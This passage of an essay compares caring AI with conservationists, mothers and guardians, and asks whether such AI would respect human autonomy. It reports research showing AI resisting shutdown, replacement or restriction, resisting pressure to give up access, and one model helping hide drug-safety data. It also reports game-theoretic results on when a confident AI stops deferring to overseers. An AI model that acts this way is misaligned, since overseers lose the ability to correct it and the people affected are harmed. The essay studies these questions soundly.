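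Now suppose the AI has studied him for years and is 95% sure that the move would be good. Acting alone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*. Asking is better only if *e* is below about 0.095, so the AI will act without asking even if he is wrong only one time in ten.

| AI's confidence that the move is good | Value of acting alone | Value of asking | Asks only if he errs less than |
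|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 − 13*e* | 46% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 9.5% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | Never better to ask |

As the AI becomes more confident, the person overseeing it has fewer of its mistakes to catch and more chances to block something good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI with no doubts will defer only to someone who never errs.

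A confident carer therefore stops asking, however sincere it is. Making it care more would not help, because if the AI cared twice as much about the father, every value in the table would double and it would stop asking at the same point.

An AI is sometimes right to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. Suppose the father errs 20% of the time and the AI is 95% confident that its action is right. If that confidence is justified, acting without asking is worth 8.5 to him and asking is worth 7.4. If the AI is overconfident and the true chance is only 70%, acting is worth 1 and asking is worth 4.4. The AI makes the same calculation in both cases and acts, so the father can't tell from its behaviour whether its confidence is justified.

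A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who is more likely to be wrong when little is at stake. If the AI's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, its incentive to ask becomes

Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*)

Here *π*′ is how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow an action as its value to him rises, and *C* is the event that he overrules the AI's best guess. The first term is large when the AI is unsure and the person's decisions closely follow his interests. The second is large when the AI expects a lot to depend on the choice and the person often overrules its best guess.

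Developers might try to keep an AI permanently unsure of itself, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but reduced its usefulness, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between an AI too certain to defer and one too uncertain to be worth having. An AI that keeps learning about people should also become justifiably more certain over time, so this protection would be weakest when the AI was most capable.

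*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person sending an AI a signal, which the AI uses to estimate his preferences. If his rationality is limited, the AI will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences, and even then it may not. The paper recommends against building AI on learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

The model has other limits, some of which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list. The game happens only once, whereas people and AI systems deal with each other repeatedly. The person's decision is also the AI's only source of information. If the AI had another source, it might disable the switch, find out what it wanted to know and then decide for itself. Most importantly, the model assumes that the AI wants what is best for the person, so it gives no assurance about an AI that doesn't sincerely care.

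### Training AI to be virtuous or subordinate

If an AI's own calculations may tell it to stop asking, developers could instead train it to have a character that accepts correction. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested what happens when the character is a good one in a more traditional sense. They gave language models three different constitutions, each with ten articles:

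- The **virtuous** constitution draws on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The AI should be truthful and just, treat every instruction as something to evaluate, and refuse to degrade itself.
- The **subordinate** constitution draws on the passages in Aristotle's *Politics* about the "natural slave". The AI should obey lawful and reasoned commands and leave it to humans to decide what is worth pursuing.
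- The **generic** constitution asks the AI to be helpful, honest and harmless.

The virtuous and subordinate versions of the model were both trained with constitutional AI. In this method, a model answers a question, another model criticises and rewrites the answer to fit a constitution, and the first model then trains on the rewritten answers. After training, both versions refused to explain how to steal a wallet. The virtuous one appealed to its own integrity, and the subordinate one to its role of serving humanity.

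Del Pinal and colleagues then measured two kinds of danger. First, they asked each model whether it would agree with 779 statements on topics such as gaining power, avoiding human monitoring and becoming more intelligent, and counted the answers that would worry them in a far more capable AI. Second, they gave each model 240 harmful requests from a standard test, such as requests for help with weapons, cybercrime or misinformation, and counted how often it gave a harmful answer. Some models had been trained only on ordinary safety questions, while others had also been trained on questions like those in the first test.

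| | Virtuous | Generic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying attitudes, ordinary safety training | 48.8% | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Worrying attitudes, with extra training on such questions | 53.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% |
| Harmful answers, ordinary safety training | 2.5% | 10.8% | 18.8% |
| Harmful answers, with extra training on the first kind of question | 9.6% | 15.8% | 22.5% |

The virtuous models were the least likely to help users do harm, but also the most likely to favor their own independence. The subordinate models were the reverse. On questions about independence from human oversight, the virtuous model with extra training gave worrying answers 65% of the time and the subordinate one 1.7%. Further training raised a generic model's rate of worrying answers from 32.3% to 52.9% when the examples were virtuous, or lowered it to 14.6% when they were subordinate.

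These figures come from a small model, Mistral-7B, but larger models showed the same pattern in their behaviour. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company, and someone with apparent authority pressed it to give up some of its access or control. In another, it read emails saying that the company planned to replace or restrict it. The virtuous models resisted more than the subordinate models in both tests. They also complied less often when an employer ordered them to do something harmful to others.

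The virtuous models did not reliably act virtuously, though. In one scenario, a drug company's chief medical officer had warned that about 3% of patients might suffer a serious reaction. An executive told the AI to release the drug and keep the medical officer's analysis out of the material for doctors. One virtuous model recognised the ethical problem but decided that its job was to carry out the plan, and did both.

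The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. The answers counted as worrying include a wish to be more creative, which is very different from a plan to take over. Del Pinal and colleagues accept that they measure an AI's independence and potential to control people, not what the AI would use them for. The constitution also explains part of the result, since a model that has learned to treat instructions as suggestions will say so.

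Under the virtuous model's constitution, the AI's ultimate good is its own excellence, and helping people is a way of achieving it, so this model is also not quite an AI aligned to care. An AI that wanted people's good for their own sake might be less concerned about its dignity and more willing to accept a shutdown. But it would still have its own view of what was good for them, and it could resist a shutdown that it thought would leave them worse off.

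### Why Anthropic puts oversight first

Del Pinal and colleagues point out that Anthropic, in its constitution for Claude, also asks for a "good, wise, and virtuous agent". But in the same document, Askell and colleagues put human oversight first during the current period of AI development, mainly because imperfect training could leave Claude with flaws it doesn't know about. People need to be able to notice and correct these flaws before they do much damage.

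Askell and colleagues also argue that people cannot yet check an AI's motives and reasoning well enough. Claude might conclude that it should resist its overseers in a particular case, and it might even be right. But people don't have the evidence Claude has, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to be an AI that people can reasonably trust on the evidence they do have.

For this reason, Askell and colleagues do not want the priority to depend on Claude's doubts about its own judgement. The AI in the off-switch game keeps asking the human because it has such doubts, and they disappear as it becomes confident. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the priority will have drawbacks, which may not be small, if Claude turns out to be right. They also expect to give AI more independence as people find better ways to establish trust.

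The father's case gives a rough idea of when it is better for an AI to always ask. If he errs 20% of the time, an AI that always asks leaves him worse off by 1.1 when its 95% confidence is justified, and better off by 3.4 when the true chance is 70%. Always asking is therefore better for him if more than about a quarter of AIs with this confidence are overconfident to that degree. If a mistake could be catastrophic, always asking would be worthwhile even if overconfidence were much rarer.

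The main objection is that an obedient AI serves whoever gives it orders. The subordinate models did more harm because users asked them to. Del Pinal and colleagues warn that someone in authority could use a very powerful obedient AI to create biological weapons or start a war. A virtuous AI would be more likely to refuse.

Anthropic's answer is that accepting oversight differs from obeying. Claude may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, and may say why, but it may not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, or resist being shut down or retrained. It should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. Askell and colleagues reason that such seizures have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could remove this check by doing their work. Australia's protection boards could not have taken so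 many children without police, nurses and clerks. None of the three constitutions that Del Pinal and colleagues tested combines a right to refuse with a duty not to resist, so their results don't show how well the combination works.

This answer deals with a wicked order better than with a wicked overseer. If an AI refuses, an overseer who controls its training can retrain it until it agrees, and the AI is not supposed to resist. Askell and colleagues say that if Anthropic's official processes were engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping and become passive, but should still not deceive anyone or resist retraining. Only other people could then stop the overseer.

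An AI that accepts correction is less of a master, but the people who can correct it gain power over everyone else. Pettit sees the same problem in the state, which needs enough power to protect citizens from one another but can use that power to dominate them. Republican writers have traditionally answered that no single person or body should rule alone. Modern ones add that citizens must be able to contest decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this requires officials to give reasons that the public can debate. Everyone must also have an equal opportunity to object, and there must be impartial forums for objections.

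Anthropic meets part of the first condition by publishing its constitution and the reasons for it. It also says it has internal safeguards against misusing its control of Claude and wants to make them easier for outsiders to trust. But the constitution gives members of the public no right to have Claude stopped or changed if they think Anthropic has trained it badly. They can complain to the company, or hope that a court or government will overrule it.

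## Where the comparison between animals and people fails

People differ from endangered animals in several ways. For example, people can complain to a company about its AI, though this is a weak way to correct it, whereas a condor can't complain to anyone. Some of these differences would protect people from the failures seen in conservation, while others would make those failures worse.

### People can speak

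An AI could ask people what hurts and what they want. When Kenya's wildlife service moved 11 rhinos to Tsavo, their vets had only symptoms to work from, whereas people would have complained about the salty water on the first day. People can also write down their wishes in case they later lose the ability to speak, so an AI would not have to guess them as relatives do.

Speech doesn't help when the stronger party hears an objection and overrules it. Ms B plainly told her doctors to turn off the ventilator, and Aboriginal activists demanded in print that "protection" end. Speech also helps little when the weaker party can't understand its options, as with Conitzer's ants.

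Language could even make things worse, because an AI might talk people into liking almost anything, which a keeper can't do with a condor in an aviary. Nobody has tried to persuade a mink that pushes open a weighted door, so its effort is in one way more reliable evidence of what it wants than what a man says after a year of talking to the AI that looks after him.

### People build the AI

Before an AI becomes powerful, people can try to decide what it will care about, whereas no endangered species chose what its rescuers would care about. People can also aim for an AI that cares for each person instead of the species. Because AI learns from a vast amount of human writing, it starts out with far more information about human lives than any keeper has about a kākāpō's.

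This advantage helps only to the extent that developers use it. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, reports Hinton's view that short-term profit drives the companies' owners and curiosity drives their researchers, so neither group starts from the question of humanity's future. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, describes the people building AI as a narrow and privileged group concentrated in a handful of companies. Everyone else has little say in what the AI learns to care about, and in that respect their position is close to a condor's.

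### A second species

Carlsmith, a philosopher who later helped write Anthropic's constitution for Claude, opens a series of essays with what he considers the most succinct argument for worrying about AI. The argument is that advanced AI would be like a second intelligent species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He calls the logic "very far from airtight". He also compares AI to arriving aliens, but concedes an important difference, which is that people get to build AI.

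He then describes Timothy Treadwell, an activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska. Treadwell loved the bears, petted them, and refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clean up the site thought Treadwell had treated the bears like people in bear costumes.

Carlsmith expects AI to pose the opposite problem, because its makers train it to seem human and it may have reasons to seem more human than it is. It will also understand people, whereas the bears did not understand Treadwell. Training on human writing should reduce an AI's ignorance about people, but it also makes care harder to verify, because an AI, unlike a bear, can write kindly to someone whose welfare doesn't interest it.

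The same training is the basis for a more hopeful view. *Are We Their Chimps?*, a 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, predicts that a superintelligence would identify with humans somewhat as humans identify with chimpanzees. The argument has three steps:

1. A sufficiently capable AI with enough knowledge will identify with humans, because it will recognise them as its precursors and share memories with them through conversations.
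2. It will want to preserve itself.
3. An agent that wants to preserve itself and identifies with humans will also preserve humans.

The post adds that people still have to design such systems well, so the argument isn't that the problem will solve itself.

Several commenters objected to the third step, pointing out that people identify with humanity and still kill one another, and that some parents kill their own children. One commenter called identification "unnecessary, and insufficient", since an AI could value people without feeling kinship with them, or feel kinship and not value them.

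Others pointed out that chimpanzees have fared badly. In response, the author cited Jane Goodall, the primatologist who campaigned for them for decades. A commenter replied that unusual intelligence wasn't what led Goodall to do this, and that leading mathematicians don't reliably become conservationists. The author thought most people neglect chimpanzees because human attention is limited, and that a superintelligence would be able to attend to more concerns.

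Limited attention may explain why threatened snakes receive so little money, but not why people clear forests they know chimpanzees live in. As another commenter said, people would readily trade away chimpanzees' welfare, numbers and freedom for things they care about more. An AI with unlimited attention could make the same trade.

That commenter also thought the two cases were not very alike, because people will build a superintelligence and chimpanzees did not build people. People therefore have a chance to shape the more powerful agent, which chimpanzees never had. But humans and chimpanzees share much of their emotional makeup through common ancestry, while an AI would have to acquire anything similar through training, so people lose one reason to hope that it would care about them.

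### Whether the record convicts only weak care

Most people care about endangered species only a little and want many other things more. Someone who trusts a caring AI could therefore argue that conservation shows how weak care fails, and that an AI built to care deeply would do better. This differs from the hope, in the dispute over slight care, that even a little care would be enough.

The reply that people cared too little is correct for many of the failures. If humanity had cared about the vaquita as parents care about a child, it would have removed the nets twenty years ago. If people had cared more, they would also have found money for the neglected lizards and snakes, and a home for the Nuremberg baboons.

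Other failures happened even though people cared a great deal. The staff who vaccinated six black-footed ferrets had every reason to want each of them to live. The black robins' rescuers put eggs back into nests because every egg mattered to them. Ms B's nurses and doctors had grown close to her. More devotion might have made some of these people more careful, but the robins' rescuers would still not have known that rim-laying ran in families, and the hospital would have been more reluctant to obey Ms B.

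Humanity as a whole is also a poor model for an AI aligned to care. The kākāpō's keepers are a better one, since looking after the birds is their job and they know most of them individually. Their care has kept the species alive, but it has also meant managing much of the birds' lives. If an AI were more like the keepers than the public, people would have less reason to fear neglect and more reason to fear being managed.

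### Threats that people caused

Conservation mostly tries to repair damage that people caused. People brought rats and cats to islands, set gillnets, and fired the lead bullets that poison condors. Even with the rescue effort, condors might have been better off if humans had never existed.

In conservation, one group of people usually does the damage and another repairs it. A hunter in California shoots a pig with lead ammunition, and a biologist later treats the condor that was poisoned by eating the carcass. A single AI that cared about people would not work against itself in this way, so one of the most common reasons conservation fails, that somebody else wants the land or the fish, would not apply. Several AIs with different aims could still come into conflict, for example if one built power stations while another treated the people who lived beside them.

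This difference could also make paternalism worse. Because humans cause most of the threats to wild animals, they can usually protect the animals by changing their own behaviour. But people also cause many of the threats to themselves and each other, for example by smoking, driving too fast and starting wars. Protecting condors from lead requires humans to restrict themselves, whereas an AI protecting people from cigarettes would have to restrict the people it was protecting.

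### More knowledge and cheaper help

More knowledge would prevent mistakes like the ferret vaccine, but the failed rescues show that it wouldn't prevent every kind of failure. Lower costs would also help, by removing choices that people face only because resources are scarce. US officials plan to shoot barred owls partly because they compete with spotted owls for the same forests. Biologists catch condors because they can't remove every lead fragment from the landscape. If they could do that cheaply, they wouldn't have to choose between keeping condors safe and leaving them free.

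But expense also limits how closely people can manage animals. Condor staff did not have the money to follow every bird all day, so they had to leave the birds alone for much of the time. An AI might be able to watch everyone continuously at almost no cost, and it could help with so many things that people no longer bothered to learn to do them. A superintelligence would therefore leave people alone only if it chose to.

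### Hinton's mothers and babies

A mother's care for her baby is about the strongest care most people know, so it is a better test of strong care than the public's feelings about frogs. It is also the model that Hinton proposes for AI. He presented the idea at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, in a talk that Rogelberg reported. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any intelligent AI agent will soon develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control.
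2. Once AI is much more intelligent than people, they won't be able to keep it submissive.
3. The only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.
4. Developers should therefore build AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby.

"If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said.

Hinton gave a fuller account that December in an interview described in TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans* (2025). He said that a great deal of evolution had gone into letting babies control their mothers. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to it, and she cares about it. He thought AI should likewise care more about people than about itself. He hoped that if one AI mother turned against people, the others would restrain her. He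 added that he had held this view for only a few months and had not read all the literature.

Hinton has since repeated the proposal. In a slide at a Toronto conference in 2026, he said that such an AI would want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. He called the idea "the best I can do here, so far".

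Hinton again compared AI to a mother at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports this alongside another of his comparisons, in which AI is a tiger cub that may devour its owners when it grows up. Four days before the talk, Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026) reported that Hinton had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. His descriptions of AI as alien and as a mother are consistent if the first refers to what companies are building now and the second to what he wants them to build.

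### Whether a baby controls its mother

A baby has a strong influence on its mother's attention but almost none on her judgement. Its crying gets her up at night, alerts her that something is wrong and makes her want to fix it, but she works out what the problem is and what to do about it. If she thinks a vaccination is good for the baby, she holds it still for the injection while it screams.

Hinton's model therefore offers some protection against weak care but very little against mistaken care. It also leaves the baby wholly in its mother's power. According to Boran, Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". He presumably means that an AI too powerful to dismiss needs to love us. On Pettit's account, our inability to dismiss it makes it a master, however loving it is.

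Hinton also argues that the care would last. A superintelligence could rewrite its own code to remove its concern for people, but he thinks it wouldn't want to. Most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because they would realise that it would be bad for the baby, and he thinks the same reasoning applies here. An agent judges a change to its goals by its current goals, so an agent that cares about someone will see that caring less would leave that person worse off.

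This is a good reason to expect strong care to persist once an AI has it, but it doesn't show that the AI will have it. The reasoning also applies to care that is slightly wrong. An AI that wanted to keep people safe no matter how much freedom they lost would see that valuing freedom more would lead it to let some people come to harm, so it would resist that correction too. By contrast, Anthropic's constitution calls for Claude not to resist retraining.

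Hinton may be less sure of this argument now. At the Tenerife festival he questioned whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would persist as it changed its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

### The missing biology

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. Boran infers that a machine can at best simulate caring, and that the simulation doesn't guarantee how the machine will act when its incentives change. A reply quoted in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees with Thagard but argues that the lack of biochemistry isn't the only problem. The reply describes simulated emotion as "strategic", which suggests that a machine would display it when that was useful.

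An AI that reliably wanted good things for a person and acted on that would keep him safe with or without hormones, so he might not mind whether it felt anything. But biology helps make a mother's care reliable. She can't easily turn off her reaction to crying, and natural selection has tested that reaction over a very long time. Developers would be trying to produce something equally dependable in a few years, and they couldn't test it on a superintelligence before one existed.

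Mothers are not perfectly reliable either. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, notes that many women don't bond with their babies immediately, and that the bond often develops through experience. This counts against Hinton's picture of maternal care as an instinct, but it partly answers Thagard, because an AI might be able to learn some of what mothers learn. Harrison Dupré adds that Hinton mentioned the social pressure on mothers to look after their children. An AI would face no such pressure unless somebody could apply it.

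Two other leading researchers proposed aims that, unlike Hinton's, would keep people in the position of adults. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted developers to hard-wire both empathy and "submission to humans", according to illuminem. Fei-Fei Li rejected the maternal framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

### Children grow up

Parents are justified in overruling a small child partly because the arrangement is temporary. The child will one day make her own decisions, and a good parent prepares her for that. Once her parents no longer control what she eats or where she lives, she will also be able to judge how they treated her and tell them what she thinks. Humans under a superintelligence might never gain that independence.

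Hinton seems to accept this. The phrase "rather limited potential" implies a permanent gap, and in the December interview he pointed out that mothers still want the best for a disabled child who will never be as intelligent as they are. Such a child is a closer parallel than a baby, but she too becomes an adult, and other people then owe her more than continued mothering.

For a long time, the usual arrangement was guardianship, in which a court gives a relative or an official the power to decide for a disabled adult. A 2006 United Nations convention recognises that disabled people have the same legal capacity as everyone else, and requires governments to provide the support they need to exercise it. In supported decision-making, a helper explains the choices in terms the person can follow, and the person decides. This works badly for someone who can't communicate any preference, and a helper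 can influence the decision by how she explains the choices. Still, it lets a much more capable party care for someone without taking over, even if the gap in ability never closes.

| Stronger and weaker party | Can the weaker one object in words? | Does the gap close? | Who else can overrule the stronger one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservationist and condor | No | No | Other people, including courts |
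| Mother and baby | No | Yes | Relatives and courts |
| Doctor and competent patient | Yes | Often, on recovery | Courts |
| Guardian and disabled adult | Usually | Rarely | Courts |
| Superintelligence and humans | Yes | Perhaps never | Perhaps only other AIs |

In each of the first four cases, the people who can overrule the stronger party are as capable as it is, as a judge is when overruling a doctor or a mother. Only other AIs would be as capable as a superintelligence, which is why Hinton relies on the other AI mothers. They could stop one that wanted to harm people, but they would be less help if they had all learned the same mistaken idea of what was good for people.

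### The Shepherd Test

*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes the Shepherd Test, which judges an AI by how it treats weaker agents. The name refers to shepherds, who protect their sheep but sometimes kill them. In the paper's example, a household robot shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that often breaks down and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot earns rewards only for how well the household runs. Researchers would watch whether it helped, controlled or sacrificed the others, and ask it to justify its actions.

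The formal version gives the AI four scores between 0 and 1:

- *I*, how far it uses the weaker agents for its own goals
- *C*, how far it controls their actions
- *K*, how much care it gives without benefiting from it
- *P*, how much priority it gives to its own survival

It passes if each score reaches its threshold. The thresholds for *I*, *C* and *P* must be far above 0.5, and the threshold for *K* lies between two limits that Bouneffouf and colleagues don't specify.

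Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for use, control and survival, and 0.4 for care. A farmer who is kind to his calves and then sells them for slaughter might score 0.9 for use, 0.95 for control, 0.5 for care and 0.9 for survival, so he passes all four. An AI that helped people generously, left them to run their own lives and would accept being switched off might score 0.1 for use, 0.2 for control, 0.9 for care and 0.1 for survival, so it fails on everything except care.

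A pass means that the AI treats weaker agents roughly as humans treat animals, not that it cares for them well. Bouneffouf and colleagues describe this as a potentially dangerous threshold, and the test could be useful as a warning of it. But they also write that an AI that passed would recognise the risks of "domesticating" humans and avoid it, and they suggest certifying AI as "Shepherd-compliant". Those statements don't fit the formula, since domestication consists largely of high control and high use. The formula also has no score for ethical justification, which they call crucial.

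Another weakness of the household example is that a toy robot has no welfare, so a robot that left it broken would not be uncaring. To test care, researchers would need weaker agents whose lives could go well or badly, and a score that fell when the stronger agent used them or refused to let them go.

### What an analogy can establish

Goodall, Treadwell's bears and a mother with her baby each suggest a different future with AI, so someone who wants a particular conclusion can usually find an example that supports it. This limits what such comparisons can prove, though they can still be useful.

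The deaths of four ferrets from their vaccine are enough to disprove the claim that sincere care always serves the one who receives it. Someone could still claim that an AI's care would serve people, because an AI might know more about viruses. To use the comparison against this narrower claim, a critic has to identify what caused the care to fail and check whether the same causes could be present with AI.

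The comparison with the panda programme holds, because AI training can also reward raising a number without helping anyone, as happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o. The comparison with the black robins' habit of laying eggs on the rim of the nest is weaker, because the genetic mechanism behind it matters little for people and only the general danger of dependence applies to them.

Understanding how a failure happens isn't enough to predict how often it will happen. In one survey, 46% of releases of threatened and other sensitive species succeeded, but that rate depends on the animals, the habitats and the methods of the 1970s and 1980s, so it can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to serve people well.

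*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, another LessWrong post, similarly criticizes the claim that a more intelligent species dominates a less intelligent one. Humans and chimpanzees fit the claim, but leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees, which are presumably more intelligent than leopards. The author suspects that humans dominate because they differ in kind from other animals. Several commenters think the difference is that humans pass on and accumulate knowledge over generations, since for most of their history humans had little more power than other animals. Nobody knows whether AI will differ in kind from humans. If it doesn't, it may never have the power over people that people have over condors, and most of the comparison won't apply.

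Better estimates will have to come from studying AI systems directly, for example by measuring how often they override users or encourage users to hand over decisions. But people can still retrain or switch off the systems being measured. An AI might care for people differently if nobody could stop it, and researchers can't yet observe whether it would.
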